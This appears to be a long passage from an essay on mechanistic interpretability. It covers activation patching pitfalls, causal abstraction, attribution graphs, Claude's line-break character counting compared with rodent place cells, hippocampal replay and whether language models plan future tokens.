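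All three methods can put a model into a state that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this can happen even when every patched value comes from a natural activation. Suppose a model's normal activations for some category fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the horizontal coordinate of (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The researchers found such shifts with three common methods, and they note that other experiments have multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

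Shifting a model's activations outside their normal range is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But if the shift activates a pathway that is normally inactive, that is a serious problem, because the model may then give the predicted answer for a reason that never applies in ordinary use. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows one way to check, by intervening at the token position where a model was thought to store its confidence in an answer and also at the next position. The interventions pushed the activations about equally far from their normal range at both positions but had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence, so being outside that range can't by itself explain the result.

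### Counterfactual tests and causal abstraction

In a counterfactual test, the researcher swaps the value of one internal variable and checks that the output changes as the hypothesis predicts, while unrelated behaviour stays the same. The researcher must work out the expected output before making the swap.

Suppose certain features represent the state under discussion. Replacing the Texas features with the California features should then change the model's answer about the state's capital from "Austin" to "Sacramento". That would also happen if the California features merely promoted the word "Sacramento", so the researcher needs a second prompt, such as one that asks for the state's largest city. If the features do represent the state, the same swap should make the model answer "Los Angeles". It should not change the answer to a question about the boiling point of water.

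Causal abstraction extends this idea to a whole algorithm. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if we can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm leads to the same output as changing the matching activations in the network.

A standard example is a task whose input is two pairs of letters. Sutter and colleagues also use this task, but with lists of numbers instead of letters. The network should answer "yes" if the letters match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. One possible algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then compares the two results.

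The base input is A, A, B, C. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". The researcher thinks a certain group of activations stores whether the first pair matches, but the group might store only the first letter. To test these two hypotheses, the researcher runs a second input, copies the group's activations from that run into the base run, and looks at the answer.

| Second input | Answer if the group stores "the first pair matches" | Answer if the group stores the first letter |
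|---|---|---|
| D, E, F, F | Yes | Yes |
| D, D, F, G | No | Yes |

With D, E, F, F, under the first hypothesis, the base run now treats its first pair as a mismatch. Both pairs are then mismatches, so the answer should be "yes", although the network answers "no" to each input on its own. The rival hypothesis also predicts "yes", because the base run would now compare D with A. The input D, D, F, G distinguishes the two hypotheses. Its first pair matches, as the base input's does, so under the first hypothesis the swap should change nothing.

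Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. A high score is evidence about Marr's algorithmic level, which covers the steps a system uses to compute its output. Brain analogies often imply that a model shares these steps with a brain. Such evidence is much harder to get from a probe or from a correlation with brain recordings.

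### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a single direction in a component's activations, instead of the whole component, can produce the predicted output by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

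$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero on every input. Only the third carries the value through. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the run on 5, although the third unit still contains 1. The difference between the runs came from the first unit and reached the output through the second, which is normally zero.

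Makelov and colleagues then found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence names two people, such as Mary and John, then repeats one name as the giver of something and stops just before the recipient. If John is the giver, the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had traced how information about the position of the repeated name passes between attention heads, and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used an automated search to find a direction in that MLP along which patching shifted the model towards the wrong name. They found another in the residual stream, where the information does pass, and compared the two. In the table, a patch that scores 100 per cent removes the model's average preference for the right name, and one that scores higher reverses that preference.

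| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that can't influence the output eliminates most of the direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. With random weights in the MLP, there was still a direction that worked, and its effect was even stronger.

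Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about distributed representations. They also call the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the MLP patch changed the model's actual answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, and they think the search failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a job, so shifting nearly half of the preference is a large effect for a single component.

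Wu and colleagues also apply the test to the three-unit network. They remove the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, patch along the rest and get 1.8 instead of 5, so a good direction fails. They get 1.8 only because they don't rescale the shortened direction to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires. With rescaling, the result is 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the network has only one output and only one direction can affect it. The small network therefore illustrates how the problem arises but can't be used to check whether the test detects it. The comparison in GPT-2 is better evidence.

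The disagreement is partly about the purpose of an explanation. A direction that reliably changes the output is useful for controlling a model, whichever route the effect takes. Someone who wants to know what the model does without intervention needs to rule out that the effect comes through the dormant route, and patching the whole component is an easy way to start.

### Too many explanations

Even without dormant routes, several explanations may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute this as "either but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough for the researchers to check every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons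 and connections that links the inputs to the output.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for places in the network where each could be running, and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations, and fewer than 2 per cent of the networks in the main experiments had exactly one valid mapping.

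XOR is unusually easy to explain, because an explanation only has to fit four combinations of inputs. When the researchers trained networks to compute more functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but only up to four functions. That suggests testing a hypothesis on as many kinds of behaviour as possible. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique, since one that lets us predict and control behaviour may be good enough. But such an explanation doesn't show that a model and a brain use the same algorithm if a different algorithm fits the model equally well.

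Sutter and colleagues found a more general problem. Researchers usually allow only linear maps between network and algorithm, which amount to rotating the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without the restriction, one can map any neural network onto any algorithm for the task it performs, under assumptions including that every layer preserves all information about the input. In experiments, flexible maps reached 100 per cent on the task with Mary and John even for language models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the result came from the map, as it can with an overpowered probe.

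Sutter and colleagues' results suggest testing maps on new inputs and preferring linear ones. When they tested a flexible map on names absent from its training data, it scored poorly, so it had partly memorised the examples. Linear maps, by contrast, fitted a language model well only as it learned the task. The researchers find this suggestive but admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some practical support, reporting no known case of a large pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though small networks trained on artificial tasks do. A linear map that works on new inputs is therefore fairly good evidence, provided the same procedure fails on an untrained network.

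Every intervention depends on assumptions that its result can't confirm. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should state these assumptions, as economists do when they make causal claims. For patching, they list three: the chosen components include all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate dormant pathways, and the measured output reflects the property of interest. They want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, number its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it were false.

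Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also found no such section in a further audit of 30 papers, but that adds little evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section is unlikely to appear. The recommendation doesn't depend on these counts, and the dispute over GPT-2 shows its value. The paper that first traced the circuit for names did not state whether it assumed that patching doesn't activate dormant pathways, so later researchers had to work out whether its conclusion relied on that assumption.

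### Attribution graphs

The methods described so far require a researcher to guess where to intervene. Attribution graphs help by showing a possible chain of steps from prompt to answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic makes these graphs.

They train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then replace the MLPs with these features to make a replacement model. Their largest replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. For any particular prompt, they then add a correction for the remaining errors and fix the attention weights at their values in the original, so that the corrected version produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

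The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error corrections and the candidate outputs. The strength of the arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection between them on this prompt. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Because the full graph can have millions of arrows, the researchers prune it, typically removing about nine-tenths of the nodes while keeping 80 per cent of the explained behaviour.

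In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from those features to "DAG".

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. The corrected version matches the original's output by construction, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it may use a different mechanism. They therefore change features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The responses mostly go in the predicted direction, with some deviations.

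Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention heads moved it. "National" appears to matter little in the example, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly by influencing attention. The features also depend on how the second network was built. Lin and Liu cite a study of a similar method, which found that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one.

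Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and report that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even these leave out parts of the mechanism. A clear graph is therefore a good reason to run a counterfactual test, but it can't show how the model handles prompts whose graphs made no sense.

### Lesions in a chip that engineers understand

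Nobody has a complete account of how a language model works, so these methods can't be checked against one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that does have such an account. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors, and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

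For the lesion study, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each affected only one or two games. No transistor in the chip is specific to a game. Each helps with a simple operation, such as adding two digits, and the games use these operations differently. But a neuroscientist who interpreted this pattern as they would in a brain might conclude that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

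Jonas and Kording also measured tuning curves and found that the activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though these transistors were only indirectly related to brightness. Other methods picked up real features of the chip, such as its clock signal, without revealing how it processes information.

The lesions did identify causes, since the games failed without those transistors. They didn't explain how the chip works because the researchers described its behaviour in terms of games, while the chip works with instructions and numbers held in registers. A counterfactual test at the level of instructions and registers would have been far more informative. Someone who suspects that a certain register holds the number of lives left in *Space Invaders* can change its value from 3 to 5 and see whether the player gets two more lives while the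 rest of the game stays the same. But they would need some idea of what a register is before they could think of that experiment.

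## Character counting and place cells

Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal count of the characters in a line and checked whether the model still ended the line in the same place. Their study therefore includes interventions as well as the analogy to place cells.

### Place cells and boundary cells in animals

Neuroscientists discovered place cells by recording from the hippocampus of rodents. *What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?* (2014) calls the area where a place cell is active its place field.

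Other cells respond to the edges of the environment. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* (2026) distinguishes border cells, which fire when the animal is close to a boundary, from boundary vector cells, which fire when a boundary is at a particular distance and direction from the animal. If a boundary vector cell fires just east of a wall, it should also fire just east of any new wall. Stewart, Jeewajee and colleagues (2014), in *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum*, tested this by placing an upright barrier inside a walled enclosure. Most of the cells that fired near the perimeter gained a second firing field in the predicted location.

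The barrier changed the rats' surroundings without manipulating the cells, so the result shows what the cells respond to but not how the rat uses their activity. *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020) provides more direct evidence that animals use place cells. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues trained mice on a spatial memory task in virtual reality, identified the place cells for the locations that mattered, and activated them with light. Activating a small number of cells was enough to bias the animals' behaviour. Place cells had been known for decades, but according to Robinson and colleagues, nobody had previously shown that they directly influence navigation.

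In another experiment, researchers silenced cells across much of dorsal CA1, a part of the hippocampus. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (2026) reports that the animals needed activity in these cells to find a location relative to their surroundings, but not relative to their own body. Silencing so much of the region affects more than its place cells, so the result is weaker evidence about place cells.

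### One line of text

Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have a fixed maximum line width. A model that continues such a document has to predict where each line ends, but its input is a sequence of token numbers that don't show how long the words are.

In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters. With the space before it, the next word, "aluminum", would end at character 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which ends at character 46 and fits.

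The model has to infer the limit from earlier lines. One earlier line in the example has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. The other complete line doesn't narrow this range. Since "aluminum" would fit if the limit were 51 or 52, even a model that counted perfectly couldn't be certain that a newline came next. Claude gave the newline a probability of 0.79.

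### From the count to the line break

Attention heads in the first layer make a rough character count. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the last newline, then it spreads its attention over recent tokens. It estimates the count from the number of tokens and their average length of about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short ones. The combined output of five such heads predicts the true count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. With eleven heads from the first two layers, this rises to 0.97.

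Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Together the ten features cover the line, and those for higher counts are active over wider ranges.

The researchers also averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a curve that twists roughly like a helix, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation among them. Each of the ten features marks a position along this curve. At most counts two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strength shows where the count falls between their positions.

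To compute how much room is left on a line, the model has to compare the character count with the line width, which it stores at the newline tokens on a similar curve. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their coordinates and adding the results. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product doesn't determine how much room is left. For example, a count of 42 with a width of 50 and a count of 35 with a width of 60 both give 2,100, but the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 25.

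A curve solves this problem because the head can rotate it. In a simplified version, counts and widths are both points on a circle with room for $T$ characters. The head moves the count $i$ forward by a fixed offset $\varepsilon$ and compares it with the width $k$:

$$\text{score} = \cos\frac{2\pi(k - i - \varepsilon)}{T}.$$

If $T$ is larger than any line width, the score is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. A head with an offset of $\varepsilon = 8$ would respond most strongly to 42 characters out of 50 and 52 out of 60, and less strongly to 35 out of 60.

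Claude has several heads that work roughly like this, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. Before the rotation, the directions for a count and the matching width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After it, the best-matching pairs have a similarity of almost 1, and each count is matched to a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern. The output of one boundary head alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the combined outputs of several heads with different offsets can.

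Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. The model represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. The researchers built a simple classifier from this geometry. Given one position where a line should break and one where it shouldn't, the classifier scores the first higher 91 per cent of the time.

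### Changing the count

In one test, the researchers removed the subspace representing the character count from an early layer and, for comparison, removed a random subspace of the same size. Removing the count subspace made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. General damage to the model would have affected other tokens too.

The researchers also changed the character count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. If the account is right, a count of 30 should make the model write "aluminum", because 20 characters would remain on the line. Changing only the six dimensions that represent the count was enough to alter where the model broke the line, and changing its estimate of the remaining characters also altered its decision. This is good evidence that Claude uses the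 count as the account describes, because each swap changes one quantity and has a predictable effect.

Gurnee and colleagues then looked for text that would make the model miscount. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

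Of 180 two-character sequences tried in the same positions, most reduced the newline's probability moderately and usually left it as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of these occur in code, such as ">>" and "}}". Sequences that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

The researchers call these cases "visual illusions", though they say they are not claiming a direct analogy with human ones. The correlation could have another cause, because code symbols might lower the model's confidence that the text is wrapped prose. But "@@" also made the model answer incorrectly when the researchers directly asked it which of two texts was shorter, and its answer depended on the length of the text after "@@". That fits the idea that the heads treat "@@" as a new starting point.

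### What the comparison with place cells adds

The likenesses and differences are easy to list.

| | Rodent | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Response to position | A place cell fires in a limited area | A feature is active over a limited range of counts |
| Coverage | Many cells together cover the environment | Ten features together cover the line |
| Response to a boundary | Some cells fire at a set distance and direction from it | Some features are active at a set distance from it |
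| The boundary itself | A wall or a drop | A limit inferred from earlier lines |
| Change of position | The animal moves | Another token arrives |
| Use | Finding a remembered place | Deciding whether to start a new line |

The first three rows belong to the positive analogy and the last three to the negative analogy. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the features' ranges widen as the count rises, but they compare this to how brains represent numbers, not to place cells, so the overall comparison involves several brain systems.

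Rodents and Claude also track position through different steps. Rodents rely partly on path integration. *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields in adulthood* (2024) describes the common view that boundaries correct the errors that accumulate in open space. Claude's heads instead attend to the newline and estimate the count again at each token. The newline anchors the count somewhat as a wall anchors an animal's map, but the two systems measure distance from the anchor differently.

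Even the narrow tuning may come partly from the researchers' method. A place cell is a single neuron, whereas the features come from a dictionary that keeps as few elements active as possible. In *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (2007), Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott simulated an animal's visual input and obtained a code for position spread across many units. Applying sparse coding, which also favours few active elements, to this code produced units with place fields. A sparse dictionary might similarly divide any smooth curve into short ranges. Gurnee and colleagues found very similar features with dictionaries of different sizes, so the division isn't arbitrary, but all the dictionaries favour sparse descriptions.

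The shape of the curve is also poor evidence of counting. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. The points formed a similar rippled curve although the simulation involved no counting, which makes it a kind of passive control. However, a linear map can slide Claude's curve along itself, which it can't do with the simulated curve. The boundary heads need this property to compare the character count with the line width.

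In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation that doesn't involve brains. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and they prove that this kind of symmetry produces curves and circles in word-embedding models. Their proof concerns words, so it doesn't directly explain a count of characters, but it shows how such shapes can arise from the statistics of text.

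The place-cell analogy gives Gurnee and colleagues a vivid description and a possible source of new experiments, but their evidence for the count, the rotation and the final comparison doesn't depend on it. They found the mechanism by following an attribution graph, and they found "@@" by checking what else the counting heads attend to. They call the parallels "suggestive" and the analogies "not perfect", so their paper uses place cells as an illustration. Their interventions provide good evidence that Claude uses these features to decide where a line ends, but nothing in the study supports the further conclusion that Claude navigates text as a mouse navigates a maze.

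### Line breaks in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looks for the same mechanism in several families of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. On text wrapped at 150 characters, Pythia-410m predicted a newline 63.8 per cent of the time at the places where a line should end, while the larger GPT-2 XL did so only 19.7 per cent of the time. T-Tech attributes such differences more to training data than to size. Models that did well usually represented the count along a smooth curve, and the dictionaries for Llama and Gemma contained features that were each active over a narrow range of counts.

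One result differed from the original. In Claude, a linear probe could read the count almost perfectly after layer 1 ($R^2$ = 0.985), but in T-Tech's seven open models the best layer ranged from 3 to 18. T-Tech used a single line width, which may explain part of the difference. When every line has a limit of 150 characters, the count also determines how many characters remain, so a probe for the count could be reading the remaining space instead, which Claude computes later. T-Tech's evidence is correlational and can't show which quantity the open models use.

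In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a helix for the character count at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B and intervened on it. Removing the helix's three dimensions sharply increased the model's errors, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. They then trained one copy of the model to predict line breaks and another only to make its helix more regular, with no training on the correct output.

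| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Fit to an ideal helix ($R^2$) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained only on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Training the helix nearly halved the error, which supports the view that the helix matters for the task. But the model with the most regular helix was not the best at breaking lines. Copying the improved helix from either trained model into the original reduced the error only to 12.9. The tidier place-like code alone therefore cannot explain most of the improvement, which must have come from other changes made during training.

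In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on text of a fixed width and removed the subspace representing the character count at different stages of training. Early in training, this had no effect. As the curve formed and the model learned to predict line breaks, removing the subspace did more and more damage.

The mechanism also appears in tasks unrelated to line breaks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a set number of words. They found three attention heads in layer 18 that respond at overlapping distances from the end. Like Claude's boundary heads, these heads align curves for the current position and the target length. The researchers also gave the model two random strings of 30 to 50 characters and patched in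 activations from the ends of shorter strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that a third string would end at about the shorter length. This is not a fully independent replication, because two of the three researchers had also worked on the Claude study, but it extends the causal evidence to another model.

### Four other ordered quantities

If place-like tiling were a general way to track position, it should also appear for other ordered quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined bracket nesting depth, code indentation, table position and number size in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. They could look for tiling only in the Gemma models, because Qwen3-4B had no dictionary to search.

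They report tiling for bracket depth and table columns. Tiling was weaker for indentation and table rows, where many features mainly detected the first level or row. They found no orderly set of features for number size. Yet in the smaller Gemma model, 12 of the top 20 features for number size had narrow peaks, compared with 7 for indentation. Counting narrow tuning curves alone would therefore have made number size seem more place-like than indentation.

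The result for brackets is less secure than it looks, because the features may distinguish "outside any brackets" from "inside some" much better than they distinguish one depth from another. In one layer of the smaller Gemma model, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 was clearly different. Probes for bracket depth scored at least 99 per cent on their training data but only 53 to 57 per cent on new data.

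Bassi and Tomar also patched the three main directions for each quantity. For indentation in the smaller Gemma model, the probe's accuracy fell from 93 to 43 per cent, while patching random directions made almost no difference. In a workshop abstract, they write that patching "causally confirms" that these directions carry the information. They are more careful in their full paper, where they note that the test measures what a probe can read, not whether the model's output depends on it. They chose directions that separate the values, so it is not surprising that a probe does badly when those directions hold the wrong value.

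They suggest that tiling is clearest when the model can compute the quantity from the current token alone. But Claude's features neatly tile character count, which depends on every token since the last newline.

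## What planning means in a brain and in a network

The line-breaking mechanism determines how long the current line is and whether the next word fits. Claims that a model plans are about words or events further ahead, and they are hard to assess because people use "planning" for several processes that can produce the same behaviour.

### Five reasons for one turn

A woman driving home from work turns left at a junction. There is a bakery down that road, and the road on the right would also take her there, but more slowly.

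| | Why she turns left | What she would do if she heard that the bakery had moved to the right-hand road |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | She turns left there every evening | Turn left |
| Memorised good move | A colleague once told her to turn left if the bridge is closed, and she has just seen the sign | Turn left |
| Look-ahead | She turns left out of habit, but pictures the bakery coming into view | Turn left and picture something else |
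| Planning | She wants bread, and she knows that this road leads to the bakery | Turn right |
| Search | She wants bread, imagines taking each road, and picks the quicker one | Compare the roads again, then turn right |

Look-ahead means representing a future state, whether or not the representation affects any choice. In planning, the representation helps bring about that future state and shapes the steps leading to it. Search means working out where several options lead and comparing them. It is one way to plan, but someone who knows only one road to the bakery can plan a trip there without search. A habit comes from repetition, whereas a person can learn a good move from a single piece of advice and use it without knowing why it works.

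Someone who sees only the car turning left can't tell which of these is happening. Moving the bakery would distinguish planning and search from the other possibilities. Showing that the woman searched would also require evidence that she considered the road she didn't take.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define planning more strictly in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*: an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. They consider this similar to how neuroscientists understand planning. The woman who takes the only road she knows, without asking whether it is a good one, would be planning by the looser definition but not by theirs.

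### Sequences in the hippocampus

Place cells sometimes fire for places where the animal isn't. In 2007, Johnson and Redish recorded from groups of hippocampal cells while rats ran through mazes with T-shaped choice points, and used the activity to work out which place the cells represented from moment to moment. As a rat made a decision, the represented place swept ahead of it, first down one path and then down the other. The sweeps ran ahead of the rat more than behind it, which suggests that they represented possible futures rather than the path it had just taken.

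This looks a lot like the woman imagining both roads. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found that activity alternated even more regularly, switching between two upcoming paths at 8 hertz. But according to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation didn't seem to directly control which path the rats chose, although it grew stronger as they approached the decision point. So there is good evidence that the rats look ahead, but less evidence that they choose a path because of it.

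Other sequences occur when the animal is asleep or standing still. Neuroscientists call them replay because many repeat a path the animal has taken, compressed into a fraction of a second. They usually coincide with sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus.

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded from up to 250 cells at once in rats looking for liquid chocolate in a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells. A rat foraged until it found chocolate in an unpredictable well, and could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed in the same place all day. For the first 19 trials of each day, every trip home started from a different well, so the combination of start and goal was always new.

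When a rat paused away from the home well, its place cells often fired in a sequence that traced a path across the arena in about a tenth of a second. More of these paths ended at the home well than at any other well, and they matched the rat's next route more closely than its last one. The match with the next route also appeared in the first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than the home well, the sequences followed the route it was about to take and represented the home well less.

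These results are hard to explain as mere repetition of earlier runs. But whatever determines the rat's destination could produce both the sequence and the run, without the sequence affecting the run. Pfeiffer and Foster cite experiments in which electrical stimulation disrupted ripples in waking animals and impaired working memory. The stimulation interrupts a sequence wherever it leads, so the impairment can't show that a sequence leading to a particular well sends the rat there. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that replay can occur without ripples, so disrupting ripples doesn't necessarily stop all replay.

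### Planning or remembering

The sequences might instead be memories. Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021) gives the example of a parent whose small children always hide in the same few places. When the parent thinks of the space behind the door, this could be a plan to look there or a memory of finding them there last time.

In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues studied how replay in rats relates to past and future behaviour. *The hippocampus as a generative model* summarises the evidence as showing that the content of replay was unrelated to the animal's next choice. Replay represented places where the animal had previously found a reward and places it hadn't visited recently. Replaying such places could protect memories the animal might otherwise lose, or improve its knowledge of the environment for later use.

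*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* also concludes that replay may not represent planning. Rats learned to avoid a maze arm where they received a shock. Most replay happened at the main reward site between trials, and only two of the four rats showed any replay just before entering the choice arms. In one of them, both replayed sequences ran up the shock arm, and the rat then chose the safe arm. This is weak evidence against planning, since an animal might well imagine the bad option to reject it. The other rat sometimes replayed the shock arm and then the safe arm, which looks like deliberation, but it did so on trials where it had no choice of arm.

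Both accounts may be right at different moments. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, when no choice was coming up, they replayed paths they had recently visited less often.

Theorists still disagree about what replay is for. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* presents a model that reproduces existing findings without assuming that replay improves behaviour, though it allows that decision-making systems could sometimes use what is replayed. *Exploring replay* treats replayed sequences as a way of optimising future behaviour, in which the brain evaluates whole sequences of updates together. According to *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal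 replay*, the precise functions of replay "remain to be determined", and replay is still hard to detect reliably.

It isn't settled that hippocampal sequences serve planning, which is a problem for anyone who wants to argue from the hippocampus to a language model. If someone found activity in a language model that represented later words in advance, as a rat's place cells represent locations on the way to a goal, the similarity would be consistent with planning, memory maintenance, or look-ahead that doesn't affect the choice. Robinson and colleagues activated place cells with light and showed that these cells can influence where a mouse goes. But to show that the sequences are plans, a researcher would have to change where a sequence leads and see whether the animal goes there instead.

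### Why a model might hold information about later tokens

Probes can sometimes predict upcoming tokens from a language model's activations. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for this. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too.

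To separate them, Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. Later positions in a text can read activations from earlier ones, so ordinary training adjusts the computation at each position partly to reduce errors further on. If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters as used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the error at position $j$, the training signal is

$$\sum_{i}\ \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j .$$

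The terms with $j > i$ encourage pre-caching. "Myopic" training drops these terms and keeps only those with $j = i$. The model can still read its earlier activations, but training no longer shapes those activations for later use. If the model then does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching was important.

They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each step $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is either 0 or 1, and has to produce

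$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n .$$

When the switch is off, the answer is the current number. When it is on, the answer requires the sines of the previous ten numbers. A small transformer can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute and store one at each step, even though that sine doesn't help with the current answer.

When the switch was on 30 per cent of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero. Probes confirmed that the ordinary model computed each sine as the number came in. It did this even when the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time, so about 90 per cent of the stored sines were never needed.

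Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of the smallest GPT-2 and measured their error in predicting the next token. The error was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that could use only the current token. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of seeing earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but that comparison is less controlled because those models had ordinary training before the myopic training.

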